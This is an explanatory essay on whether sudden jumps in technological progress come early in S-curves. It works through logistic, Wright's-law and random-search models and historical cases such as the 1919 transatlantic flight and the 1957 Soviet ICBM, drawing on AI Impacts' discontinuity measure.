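# Do jumps in technological progress come early in an S-curve, and what should forecasters conclude?

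## S-curves, learning curves and how a jump is measured

Economists and engineers often describe a technology's progress as an S-curve, in which performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears some limit. They sometimes add that sudden jumps in performance come near the start of the curve. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, gave one of the fuller versions of this claim. In his account, inventors work for years or even decades against a known barrier. Research is most productive just after a breakthrough, and its returns then decline more or less continuously until the next barrier. One of his examples is the marine chronometer. Scientists of Newton's time knew that navigators needed a clock that kept time despite a ship's motion, but nobody could easily make good enough spring steel until Huntsman developed his crucible process in the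 1740s.

Whether jumps cluster at the start has to be determined from data, because a smooth S-curve has no jumps anywhere. Jumps might fall at any point in a technology's history, or most technologies might have none. Ayres claimed only that his model was "qualitatively consistent" with the S-shape. Testing whether jumps come early requires deciding which curve to use, how large an advance must be to count as a jump, and from what date to measure "early".

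### Performance and adoption

A technology's performance and its adoption both follow S-curves, and the two are easy to confuse. A performance S-curve tracks how well the technology does its job, such as the speed of a ship or the number of transistors on a square inch of silicon. An adoption S-curve tracks how many people use it.

The adoption curve comes from the way people decide to buy. As an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, explains, Everett Rogers proposed in 1962 that some people take up a novelty for its own sake while most wait for others to go first. In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing analyst, turned a similar idea into an equation, which in its usual form reads

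dS/dt = (p + q·S/N)·(N − S)

Here S is the number of people who have adopted by time t, N is the number who will ever adopt, p is the rate at which people adopt independently, and q is the rate at which they adopt by imitation. Sales start slowly because there are few users to imitate, speed up as users multiply, and tail off because few non-users remain. The landline telephone took 60 years to reach 80% adoption, and colour television took 15.

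The ceiling N on adoption is a number of buyers, while physics and materials set the ceiling on performance. The two curves therefore need not level off together, and a product can keep improving after its market is full. Sales can also rise steeply while the product hardly changes, so the steep middle of an adoption curve is not evidence of a jump in performance.

The simplest equation for an S-curve of performance is the logistic, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published in 1838 as a model of population growth:

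dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

For a technology, y is performance, t is time, and dy/dt is how fast performance rises. K is the ceiling, and r is the proportional growth rate when performance is still far below it. The bracket (1 − y/K) is the share of the ceiling not yet reached. Growth is nearly exponential while y is small, because the bracket is close to 1, and slows towards zero as y approaches K. Bass's equation reduces to this one when p is zero, with q replacing r and N replacing K.

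Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 units and r is 0.2 per year. At a performance of 10 units, the technology gains about 2 units a year, or nearly 20%. At 500 it gains 50 units a year, the most it ever will, but that is only 10%. At 900 it gains 18 units, or 2%. Progress is therefore fastest exactly halfway to the ceiling in absolute terms, but in percentage terms it is fastest at the very beginning and slows from then on. On a logarithmic scale, the slow start of the S disappears, and the curve starts out straight and then flattens.

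This counts against the claim that jumps come early. A forecaster who extends the early part of a logistic curve as an exponential will always expect too much, because percentage growth falls throughout, while one who extends it as a straight line will expect too little as long as the curve is still steepening. Both errors build up gradually, without a leap in any single year. The forecaster also can't easily estimate the ceiling, K, from early data, because curves with very different ceilings look almost the same at that stage. A jump requires something the equation leaves out, such as a new method with its own ceiling.

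Long records of performance usually span several methods. *The real cost of sequencing*, an article on the computing demands of DNA sequencing, describes the decades of roughly exponential growth in computer hardware as a superposition of many S-curves, one for each technology. Similarly, sailing ships, steamships and aircraft each had their own curve, while the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing spans all three. A field can therefore be late on the curve of its current method, where progress flattens, even if the record across all methods shows no sign of slowing.

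### Wright's law and Moore's law

Two other regularities describe improvement with no ceiling at all. Wright's law, also known as the learning curve or experience curve, goes back to Theodore Wright's study of aeroplane costs in 1936. In symbols it is

c(x) = c₁·x^(−b)

where x is the cumulative number of units that producers have ever made, c(x) is the cost of the latest unit, c₁ is the cost of the first, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies cost by 2^(−b), whether the doubling is from one unit to two or from one million to two million. A learning rate of 20% means that 2^(−b) equals 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64, the eighth about $51, and the 1,024th, ten doublings on, about $11. Solar panels have followed roughly this rate. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021)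 writes the law for performance instead of cost: performance equals a constant times cumulative production to a positive power.

According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, not improvements from new designs. Researchers have since fitted his law to whole classes of product, in which new designs replace old ones. A good fit over such a class can hide these design changes, which are an obvious place to look for jumps.

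Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's observation in 1965 about the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form it is steady exponential improvement in time:

Q(t) = Q₀·e^(kt)

where Q₀ is performance at the starting date and k is the growth rate. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) applies this "Generalized Moore's Law" to every technological domain. The rates differ enormously. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites a range from 3.1% to 65% a year, with each domain's own rate roughly constant over time. Compounded yearly, the slowest of these doubles performance in about 23 years and the fastest in about 17 months.

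Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production and Moore's law predicts it from time, yet they often yield the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) explains why. If cumulative production x grows at a constant rate g, so that x equals x₀·e^(gt), then Wright's law makes cost proportional to e^(−bgt), an exponential decline at the rate b times g. With a 20% learning rate and cumulative production that doubles every two years, cost falls by about 10.6% a year. In the paper's data on 51 products and technologies, cumulative production did mostly follow a fairly smooth exponential, so there are few cases where the two laws can be told apart. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the two laws and four others on 62 technologies and found that Wright's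 law forecast best.

It is harder to show that experience lowers costs than to show that a learning curve fits the data. Experience may lower costs, but lower prices also increase demand and therefore production. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge this complication but leave it aside. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites work in which performance kept improving exponentially even where the number of patents, a rough measure of effort, did not grow exponentially.

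The choice between the laws can decide whether an event looks like a jump. Suppose a wartime programme suddenly increases spending on a device and multiplies its cumulative output eightfold in a single year. With a 20% learning rate, the device's cost falls by almost half. This is an abrupt departure from trend when cost is plotted against time, but when cost is plotted against cumulative production it is the usual result of three doublings.

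### Years of progress

To compare jumps in things as unlike as bridges and explosives, one needs a common unit. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, supplies one. AI Impacts collected past cases of abrupt progress to inform its expectations about artificial intelligence, and it measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance arrived. The calculation takes the gain since the last record, divides it by the past yearly rate, and subtracts the years that actually went by:

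discontinuity = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts gives an example in which the last value was 600 units five years ago, the trend had been 2 units a year, and a new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years and large if it is worth at least 100, so this one is moderate, just short of large. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values.

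The unit measures how surprising an advance is given the past trend, which can be far out of proportion to the advance's size. Going from 600 to 800 is an improvement of one third. Had the trend been 20 units a year, the same step would have been ten years of progress made in five, putting it only five years ahead of trend, and AI Impacts would not have counted it. Large discontinuities are easy to reach when progress is slow and nearly impossible when it is fast. Where performance grows 3.1% a year, ten extra years of progress is a gain of about 36%, but where it grows 65% a year, ten extra years is a gain of about 150-fold. A fast-moving field with no discontinuity by this measure may still have had advances that startled its practitioners.

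The measure subtracts the years elapsed so that catching up with the trend doesn't count as a jump. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a record that stands still for a hundred years and then makes all the expected progress at once, which scores zero.

The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on how one draws the earlier trend. The researchers at AI Impacts chose by judgement between a straight line and an exponential, took the average rate between the first and last points of their chosen stretch, and recognised a new, faster trend only at its third point. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. So a researcher also judged whether each discontinuity clearly departed from a well-formed trend, and labelled it "robust"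 if it did. Ten events were judged both large and robust, in a set of 38 trends that the group had picked because they looked likely to contain jumps.

A jump is a step up in level, while a change in growth rate is a lasting change of slope that can happen without any step. Suppose the record in the example had risen from 600 at 4 units a year instead of 2. Fifty years later it would also stand at 800, fifty years ahead of the old trend, without an abrupt change in any year. Land speed records came close to this. Shortly after the first jet-propelled car, the pace of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years against linear progress across all the records. In aviation, a step and a steeper slope came together in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, beat the airspeed trend by 19 years and average yearly gains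 rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour.

Gaps in the data can make a change of slope look like a step. If there were no records from the fifty years in which the measure went from 600 to 800, the formula would give 100 years of progress minus the 50 that passed. That would count as a moderate discontinuity of 50 years, although no jump took place. AI Impacts tried to exclude points where it suspected earlier records were missing.

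Fast but steady growth has no step or change of slope, even if it looks dramatic to someone who checks once a decade. The ratings of the best chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Telecommunications performance, measured as bandwidth times distance, had no jump of that size between 1840 and 2015.

### Three meanings of "early"

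A jump can come early in the life of a technology, soon after a new method enters an established record, or early relative to when the technology becomes economically important. These senses of "early" can differ greatly, as the Atlantic telegraph shows.

A technology's age is counted from its invention or from the first recognisable attempt. The Great Western Railway was already using the telegraph for signalling in July 1839, as Communications of the ACM notes, so the technology was at least 19 years old when the first cable crossed the Atlantic in 1858. Whether 19 years is early is partly subjective, and the starting date is often even harder to settle. Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* calculates the average wait from the start of a technology to its first big discontinuity. The average was 1,055 years when counted from the first mention of each technology, because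 printing, aviation and others have very long prehistories. It was 88 years when Sempere left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's own start if that was later. Ayres avoids the problem by counting from the breakthrough, but this makes the breakthrough come first by definition and leaves out the decades of failed attempts before it.

Presence in an established record starts when a new method first sets a record previously held by other methods. Ships had carried every message across the Atlantic since Columbus. The 1858 cable was the telegraph's first entry in that record, and AI Impacts puts the discontinuity at 2,085 years for a short message. Measured from that first entry, the jump came as early as possible. This is partly a result of the method of measurement. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points before it calls anything a discontinuity, so a new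 method's first result can count as a jump only if the quantity had already been measured.

A technology becomes economically important when people come to rely on it. The 1858 telegraph cable took a day to send a message the length of a couple of tweets and failed after three weeks, according to Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*. Telegraph adoption did not peak until 1920. Korzekwa suspects that first versions commonly have little practical use and then improve quickly, though he gave about a 50% chance that at least one of his four proposed patterns is mostly wrong. The electric light partly fits this pattern. The idea was some 60 years old in 1878, when bulbs lasted a few minutes and Thomas Edison set his staff to find one that would burn for days or weeks. A durable bulb therefore came late in the electric lamp's development, but early relative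 to the lamp's economic importance.

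## Models of why progress might be fastest at the start

Several theories of invention imply that a technology improves fastest when it is new. Others imply a slow start, as with Edison's lamp, which took about 60 years to become useful. The theories disagree partly because they measure progress in different units. Progress can be fast in percentage terms but slow in absolute terms, or fast per experiment but slow per year. Early progress can also be fast without a jump, if the rate declines smoothly from the first day.

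### Percentage growth and absolute growth

A logistic curve grows fastest in percentage terms at the very start and fastest in absolute terms at half its ceiling, so the two peaks can be decades apart. A technology that starts at 10 units, with a ceiling of 1,000 and a growth rate (r) of 0.2 per year, takes about 23 years to reach 500, where it gains the most units per year. Neither peak is a jump. In the year around the midpoint, the technology gains about 50 units, compared with an average of about 21 a year until then. By AI Impacts' formula, that is 2.4 years of progress in one year, which puts the curve 1.4 years ahead of a linear trend, short of the minimum of ten for a discontinuity. The curve is always behind an exponential trend.

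The choice of units matters in real data too. Ayres reports figures on rayon tyre cord that Richard Foster, a management consultant, published in 1986. The first $60 million of research raised the cord's performance by 800%, the next $15 million by 25%, and the last $25 million by 5%. If performance started at 1, it rose to 9, then 11.25, then about 11.8. In percentage terms, returns fell from the start: each million dollars raised performance by about 3.7% (compounded) in the first stretch, 1.5% in the second, and 0.2% in the third. In absolute terms, each million added about 0.13 units, then 0.15, then 0.02, so returns were slightly higher in the second stretch than in the first. Because the data treat the first $60 million as a single block, they don't show whether the earliest spending improved performance much.

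### Slow starts and breakthroughs

Foster also gave the textbook explanation for a slow start, which Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) summarise in *Choosing Technology*. At first, engineers spend most of their effort on learning, experiments and failures, so measured performance hardly improves. Once they know what works, the same effort improves performance much more, until they approach physical limits. A new field also has few researchers, which slows its progress per year. But that can't explain a slow start on Foster's graphs, because they plot performance against cumulative research effort rather than time.

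Gans and colleagues point out that this explanation makes the slow start partly a matter of choice. A firm that explores for a long time will show little early improvement, while a firm that exploits what it already knows will improve sooner but may then get stuck. In their example, Better Place, an electric-car start-up, built its business around the lithium-ion batteries of the late 2000s and used battery-swapping stations to get around their short range. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Tesla sold a luxury car first and kept developing the battery, whose cost fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018. If founders' strategies can change the shape of the curve this much, a slow start is common but not inevitable.

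Ayres reached nearly the opposite conclusion by counting from the breakthrough. His clearest example is steel. Smelting iron ore takes a furnace at about 1,100°C, but refining the product into steel in bulk takes more than 1,540°C. Another 50 degrees was therefore worth little to a furnace running at 1,300°C, but an enormous amount to one running at 1,500°C. Henry Bessemer reached the higher temperature in the 1850s by blowing air through the molten iron. The next 50 degrees were again worth much less. So a furnace's usefulness could jump even if its temperature rose smoothly.

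Ayres argues that after such a breakthrough, researchers take the best opportunities first and each further improvement takes more money. He admits that data on this are scarce. The best he found were John Enos's figures on oil refining. The Burton process of 1913, which cracked heavy oil into petrol and doubled the yield per barrel, cost $92,000 to develop. Its main successors cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and improved performance by 22%, 35% and 25% respectively. Performance did not improve further after 1942. These figures support the claim that early research is very productive, although Enos measured the later gains differently from Burton's. They are weaker evidence that returns decline continuously, because each million dollars spent improved performance by about 3% for the first two successors and under 2% for the third.

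Ayres was inconsistent about how productive research is at the start. In the summary of his 1987 report, he describes it as most productive immediately after the breakthrough, but in the main text he allows that returns probably rise at first, as researchers build up shared knowledge and techniques. In the journal version, *Barriers and breakthroughs* (Ayres 1988), returns climb rapidly to a peak before they decline. This brings him much closer to Foster. The remaining disagreement is mostly about when to start counting, since Foster includes the early period of trial and error and Ayres puts much of it before the breakthrough.

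Even if returns to research fall from the start, annual progress may not. If each researcher achieves 10% less every year while the number of researchers grows by 30%, annual progress increases by 17% each year. It keeps increasing until growth in the number of researchers drops below about 11%. This is compatible with Ayres's claim that the most valuable inventions tend to come early, because he adds that by far the greatest number of advances come much later.

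### Wright's law with constant and growing output

Wright's law has no slow start. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 20% as a typical learning rate. Suppose a factory with that rate makes 1,000 units a year from its opening. It finishes its tenth unit on the fourth day, and by then the cost per unit has fallen by more than half. By the end of the first year, the cost is 89% below that of the first unit. It falls another 20% in the second year, 12% in the third, 9% in the fourth and 3% in the tenth.

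Progress is fastest at the start when output is constant, because each doubling of cumulative output then takes twice as long as the one before. If cumulative output grows by 25% a year, cost falls by about 7% every year, and progress is no faster at the start. Growing output is much more common than constant output in the data of Lafond and colleagues.

The 89% fall in cost also depends on counting from the first unit. If engineers had already made 100 prototypes when the factory opened, cost would fall by 54% in the first year. If 10,000 units had already been made, the same year's output would cut cost by 3%. A technology that builds on experience with an older one therefore makes much less early progress.

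None of this produces a jump if output is constant, because each year's percentage fall is smaller than the last, so cost stays above the exponential trend of previous years. A jump over time requires a surge in production, and the same number of extra units lowers cost more when a technology is young. If only one unit has ever been made, another 1,000 amount to ten doublings of cumulative production and cut cost by 89%. If producers have already made 100,000, the same 1,000 units cut cost by about 0.3%.

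### Progress as the best of many trials

Wright's law describes steady improvement without explaining it. Search models offer an explanation by treating invention as a series of random trials from which producers keep the best result. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, showed that random search in a fixed set of possibilities is consistent with a power law like Wright's. Such a search is also consistent with three patterns missing from Wright's equation: slower improvement at first, irregular steps, and an eventual end to cost reduction.

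McNerney and colleagues give a simple version. Each trial draws a new cost at random between 0 and 1, and the producer adopts it if it is below the current cost, c. The chance of this is c. When it happens, the new cost averages c/2, so a success halves the cost on average. The expected fall per trial is therefore c times c/2:

dc/dt ≈ −c²/2

The solution falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of trials, and the exact average is 1/(1 + t). Late successes cut the cost by as large a percentage as early ones, but they are rarer because each halving of the cost also halves the chance that the next trial will succeed.

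Records become rarer in the same way for almost any kind of trial. If n trials are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the latest sets a record with probability 1/n, as Krug explains in *Records in a changing world*. Adding these probabilities over all n trials gives an expected total of about ln n + 0.58 records. Ten trials produce 2.9 records on average, a thousand produce 7.5, and a million produce 14.4, so about half the records from a million trials come in the first thousand.

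Krug identifies a difficulty for forecasters. Once many records have been set, the record before any given one came, on average, about halfway through the trials made before the later one. But the expected wait for the next record is infinite, because some of the possible waits are extremely long.

Whether records also thin out from year to year depends on the number of trials. With the same number every year, the chance that year n contains a new record is 1/n, which is 10% in the tenth year and 1% in the hundredth. If the number of trials multiplies by a factor a every year, the chance approaches a constant instead:

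P = (a − 1)/a

If trials double every year, the chance of a record is 100% in the first year (when any result is a record), 67% in the second and 57% in the third, and then falls toward 50%. If trials grow by 25% a year, it falls toward 20%. Exponential growth in trials removes most of the early clustering, just as growing output does under Wright's law.

These results assume that nobody learns from earlier trials. This formula comes from Yang, who wanted to explain why athletes break Olympic records so often. According to Krug, Yang estimated that the population of competitors grew by about 8% between Games, too slowly to explain the records. In a later model by Ballerini and Resnick, the average athlete improves by a fixed amount each time, so the chance of a record levels off above zero even if the number of athletes never grows. If engineers similarly improve their average attempt by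 building on earlier ones, records may continue at a steady rate after the early years.

### How large the record steps are

The pace of early progress depends on how large each improvement is, as well as how often records occur. The size of the improvements depends on how often trials produce extreme results. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, analyzes the exponential distribution, in which very large results are rare. Because this distribution is memoryless, each new record beats the previous one by the same average amount, however high the previous one was. If that average is one unit, the second record is typically about twice the first, but the tenth is only about 11% above the ninth. The largest percentage improvements therefore come early, even when records arrive at a constant rate per year.

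Under a power law, very large results are much more common. The probability that a trial exceeds x is x^(−β), so a smaller β means more extreme results. The steps do not shrink in percentage terms. If β is 2, every new record has a 1% chance of being at least ten times the old one, whether it is the second record or the fiftieth. The simple cost model above is an example, because a cost drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 gives a power law with β = 1 when performance is measured in units per dollar.

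Economists disagree about which kind of distribution inventors draw from. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) tries to explain why US patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In Kortum's model, breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) explains that Kortum gets steady exponential growth by combining exponentially growing numbers of trials with power-law draws. A constant flow of new ideas is then enough to sustain this growth, because each idea brings a proportional improvement.

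Jones doubts that assuming a power law should be necessary. In his model, ideas are recipes that combine existing ingredients, so N ingredients allow 2^N recipes. If N grows exponentially, researchers evaluate recipes so fast that the quality of the best one grows steadily even if recipe quality follows an exponential or normal distribution. Improvements become smaller, so they have to become more numerous to keep growth steady. Jones argues that the rising annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications fit this model better than one with a constant flow of improvements.

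Jones's model implies that jumps get smaller as the number of ingredients grows. If the draws are exponential, 10 ingredients give 1,024 recipes and about 7.5 records, and the next record improves on the last by about 13%. With 100 ingredients there are about 70 records, and the next improvement is 1.4%. Average growth can stay the same, but it comes in a few large steps at first and many small ones later. This is one of the better theoretical reasons to expect early jumps. It is still an extrapolation, because Jones models the productivity of a whole economy rather than the record of a single technology, and patent counts are only a rough measure of how often the best technique improves.

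Search models can also accommodate Ayres's breakthroughs. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, treat applied research as a search in a given distribution and basic research as something that shifts the distribution. The productivity of applied research then depends on the gap between basic knowledge and the technology in use. A discovery that opens a new distribution in effect resets the count of trials. If an old method has had 1,000 trials, the next has a 0.1% chance of improving on the best result so far, while the second trial of a new method has a 50% chance of improving on the first, though the new method may still be worse than the old one. If such discoveries keep coming, bursts of progress will follow them throughout a field's history, rather than occurring only near its start.

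### Complex designs and bottlenecks

Real technologies have many parts, and changing one often affects others. McNerney and colleagues include this in their full model. A design has n components, each with its own cost, and each component affects d components including itself. A trial picks a component at random and draws new costs for everything that it affects. The producer accepts the change only if the total cost of that group falls. After many trials, cost follows

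c(t) ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. The number of components has no effect on the long-run rate, but the connections between them slow it down, because a trial then succeeds only if several random changes turn out well together. If γd is 1, each doubling of trials halves the cost. If γd is 3, each doubling cuts it by about 21%, close to the typical learning rate.

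The model also has a slow initial phase, which lasts longer in designs with more components. McNerney and colleagues approximate the whole path as

c(t) = c(0)·(1 + t/t₀)^(−1/(γd))

where t₀ is roughly the length of the initial phase. Take t₀ as 100 trials and γd as 3. Cost falls by 21% over the first 100 trials, 13% over the next 100 and 9% over the 100 after that. A pure power law with the same exponent would cut cost by 78% between the first trial and the hundredth. The initial phase therefore removes the implausible plunge at the beginning of Wright's law, although progress per trial is still fastest at the start.

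Progress per year can start slowly and then speed up, even if there is no ceiling and the researchers' methods don't change. If the total number of trials grows by 25% a year, cost in this example falls by less than 1% a year when the total is ten, by about 4% when it is 100, and eventually by about 7%. A slow start on a graph against time is therefore weak evidence for Foster's explanation in particular.

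Jumps appear in the model when some components are harder to improve than others. McNerney and colleagues define the design complexity, d*, as the value of d for the component that limits progress most, and it replaces d in the long-run formula. A component can improve through a change to itself or to any component that affects it, so each component has a smallest group through which it can improve. The size of the largest of these groups is d*. Larger groups are much harder to improve. Suppose a group's total cost has fallen to half the starting cost of one component. A trial that picks the group succeeds 12.5% of the time if it has two members, but only about 0.26% of the time if it has four.

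In one of their simulations, a design with seven components had a single worst bottleneck of this kind. As the other components became cheaper, the bottleneck came to account for most of the total cost. Nearly all trials then made little difference, but the rare one that improved the bottleneck cut the cost sharply. A second design had four equally slow components, and their separate improvements averaged out into a fairly smooth decline in cost. In this model, the large steps come after the easy improvements, contrary to the claim that jumps come early. After a very long time, the large steps become even rarer.

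McNerney and colleagues proposed testing their model by calculating d* from design structure matrices and comparing it with how fast each technology improved, but they did not carry out the test. Engineers already use these tables to record which parts of a design affect which others, and one covers a car's brake system with 13 components. The difficulty of improving a single component, γ, is hard to measure separately. The model also draws new costs without regard to earlier attempts, and McNerney and colleagues concede that an intelligent designer should do better.

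### When each model predicts early jumps

The models differ on when progress is fastest, but most of them predict early jumps only under particular conditions.

| Model | When percentage progress per year is fastest at the start | When jumps come early |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | Always | Never |
| Wright's law | When output is roughly constant | When production surges while few units exist |
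| Barriers and breakthroughs | When returns fall from the breakthrough and research effort grows slowly | When the count starts at the breakthrough |
| Random trials, power-law draws | When the number of trials per year grows slowly | When the number of trials per year grows slowly |
| Random trials, exponential draws | When trials do not grow combinatorially | Always, in percentage terms, because the steps shrink |
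| Design complexity | When the number of trials per year is roughly constant | When a dominant bottleneck gives way early, which is unlikely |

For random trials with power-law draws, how long records cluster early depends largely on how fast research grows. Kortum's sixfold rise in research employment over four decades is about 4.6% a year. If trials in a new field grew at that rate, the chance of a record would be about 12% in the tenth year and 5% in the fiftieth, then settle at a little over 4%. Records would still cluster noticeably in the first decades. If trials doubled every year, as they might in a fashionable field, the clustering would be almost over by the fourth year.

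## How smooth trends produce a jump when one method overtakes another

A record can jump even if every method competing for it improves smoothly. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a report on AI Impacts' historical cases, suggests this might happen when a new method improves faster than the old one but a threshold keeps it out of the record until it is already far ahead. Without the threshold, the record would start improving faster when the new method overtook the old one, but it wouldn't jump.

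### Overtaking without a threshold

Suppose an old method starts at 100 units of performance and improves by 2% a year, while a new method starts at 1 unit and improves by 30% a year. After t years they stand at 100 × 1.02^t and 1.3^t. These are equal when

t = ln 100 / (ln 1.3 − ln 1.02) ≈ 19

Both methods perform at about 146 units in year 19. The record across all methods grows by 2% a year until then and by 30% a year afterwards. Its growth speeds up abruptly, but the record itself doesn't jump, because the new method only matches the old one when it takes over.

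If people measure the record rarely, the bend can look like a small jump. A year of 30% growth equals about 13 years of progress at the old rate, so yearly measurements would show a discontinuity of about 12 years in the first full year after the crossing. With monthly measurements, each step would be about one year ahead of trend.

The land speed record followed a similar course, speeding up without a jump from its overall linear trend. AI Impacts notes that no wheel-driven car has held the record since 1964, because jet-powered vehicles took over. When AI Impacts divided the record into several shorter trends, it found jumps of 12 and 13 years for early jet vehicles, but not for the first one. As expected for a bend, the first jet car came in near the old record, and the faster growth showed up only in later runs.

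Overtaking can be more abrupt if the new method improves in large steps. In 1942 the German V-2 rocket reached 85,000 metres, twice the height reached by shells from the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of 1918. AI Impacts measures this jump as 120 years of progress at the previous rate, though it does not list the V-2 among its large robust discontinuities. Grace suspects that rocket altitudes had been visibly catching up with artillery for some time.

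### Adding a threshold

Now suppose the record has an entry requirement that the new method can't meet until year 25. By then the new method performs at about 706 units and the old one at 164. The size of the jump, in years of the old trend, is

ln(706/164) / ln 1.02 ≈ 74

The new method improves by 30% that year, the same as in any other year. The record jumps because it takes in six years of the new method's growing lead at once.

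If d is the number of years between the crossing and the new method's entry, the general formula is

jump = d × (ln(1 + new growth rate) / ln(1 + old growth rate) − 1)

In the example, each year of delay adds about 12 years to the jump, so a delay of just over eight years would make it large by AI Impacts' definition. If the new method met the requirement before year 19, there would be no delay and no jump. The same requirement causes a much larger jump when the old method has almost stopped improving. If the old method's growth rate were 10% instead of 2%, a six-year delay would produce a jump of only about 10.5 years.

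### The Atlantic flight of 1919

In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland. They took around 16 hours and averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that this jump in passenger speed equaled 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

Liners had improved slowly. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, steamships took more than 10 days to cross the Atlantic in the late 1830s and about 6 days by the 1870s. The record speed rose from 18.6 knots in 1884 to about 26 knots (30 miles per hour) in 1909. The 351-year figure implies a long-run gain of about a quarter of a mile per hour per year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* shows that aeroplanes gained an average of 16 miles per hour per year between 1903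 and the mid-1950s.

The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, the same as the ocean liner record six years later. If it had crossed the Atlantic at that speed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend, too little to count as a discontinuity. This comparison favors the Flyer because it uses the plane's top speed but the ship's average speed over thousands of miles. Grace thinks the Flyer was probably not ahead at all on a consistent comparison.

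But the Flyer could not cross the Atlantic. The first planes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. When a plane first made that crossing in 1919, the Atlantic speed record reflected 16 years of improvement in planes' speed all at once. Planes did not suddenly get faster that year, and the airspeed record had no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate until 1956.

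Planes needed enough range to cross the ocean without stopping because stops took so much time. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, another crew crossed in several hops. Their longest hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole journey took more than ten days, about as long as steamships took in the late 1830s.

The First World War, as well as limited range, may have delayed the flight. The *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, had offered a large prize for a crossing but suspended it during the war. Without the war, someone might have crossed earlier in a slower plane, which would have made the jump smaller, although the war also sped up aircraft development.

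The size of the jump also depends on the trend fitted to the ocean liner records. The 351-year figure assumes linear progress. An exponential through the 1884 and 1909 records rises by about 1.4% a year, which would put the 1919 flight about 94 years ahead of trend. By AI Impacts' definition, that is still a substantial jump, but not a large one.

### The intercontinental missile of 1957

The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, made its first successful test flight in August 1957. By Grace's rough calculation, it cut the minimum time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours by aircraft to around 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the missile averaged about 10,000 knots, a jump of about 500 years of progress. The speed is uncertain, but AI Impacts is confident that the jump was at least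 100 years, because a missile too slow to produce a jump that large could not have crossed the ocean.

This follows from the physics of ballistic flight. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its journey, so how far it travels depends on how fast it is going when its engines stop. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at the most efficient angle, 45 degrees, has an average speed over the ground of

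v = √(gR/2)

where R is its range and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A range of 1,600 miles requires about 6,900 knots, close to Grace's figure of about 7,000. For the jump to be under 100 years, the missile would have had to average less than 2,314 knots. At that speed it would have landed less than 300 km away.

A ballistic missile's range depends on its speed, whereas a slow aeroplane can fly a long way if it carries enough fuel. To reach the required range, a missile therefore had to travel far faster than any aircraft that had crossed the Atlantic.

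Rockets had overtaken aeroplanes in speed long before 1957. The V-2, which Germany fired at cities in 1944, carried a one-tonne warhead 320 km, according to Gainor (2011), in *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*. By the formula above, it averaged about 2,400 knots over the ground. The fastest Atlantic crossing by aircraft at that time had averaged 174 knots. Soviet missiles then flew further, as US intelligence estimated in a *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department. The formula gives these speeds for their ranges:

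| Missile or distance | Range | Average ground speed required |
|---|---|---|
| V-2, 1944 | 320 km | 2,400 knots |
| Soviet missile, 1954 | 650 km | 3,500 knots |
| Soviet missile, 1956 | 1,300 km | 4,900 knots |
| Non-stop Atlantic crossing | 2,600 km | 6,900 knots |

None of the three missiles appears in the Atlantic record, although each was many times faster than the aircraft that held it.

### Whether rocket trends could have predicted the missile jump

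Grace argues that someone watching these trends could plausibly have forecast the jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, so delivery speed would jump once rockets were fast enough to have intercontinental range. It helps to test whether the size of the jump was predictable separately from whether its date was.

The size of the jump was predictable from the physics. Anyone who knew the formula could have calculated that the first ballistic missile to cross the Atlantic would average at least about 7,000 knots. By interpolation from AI Impacts' figures, that speed alone would have meant a jump of roughly 340 years.

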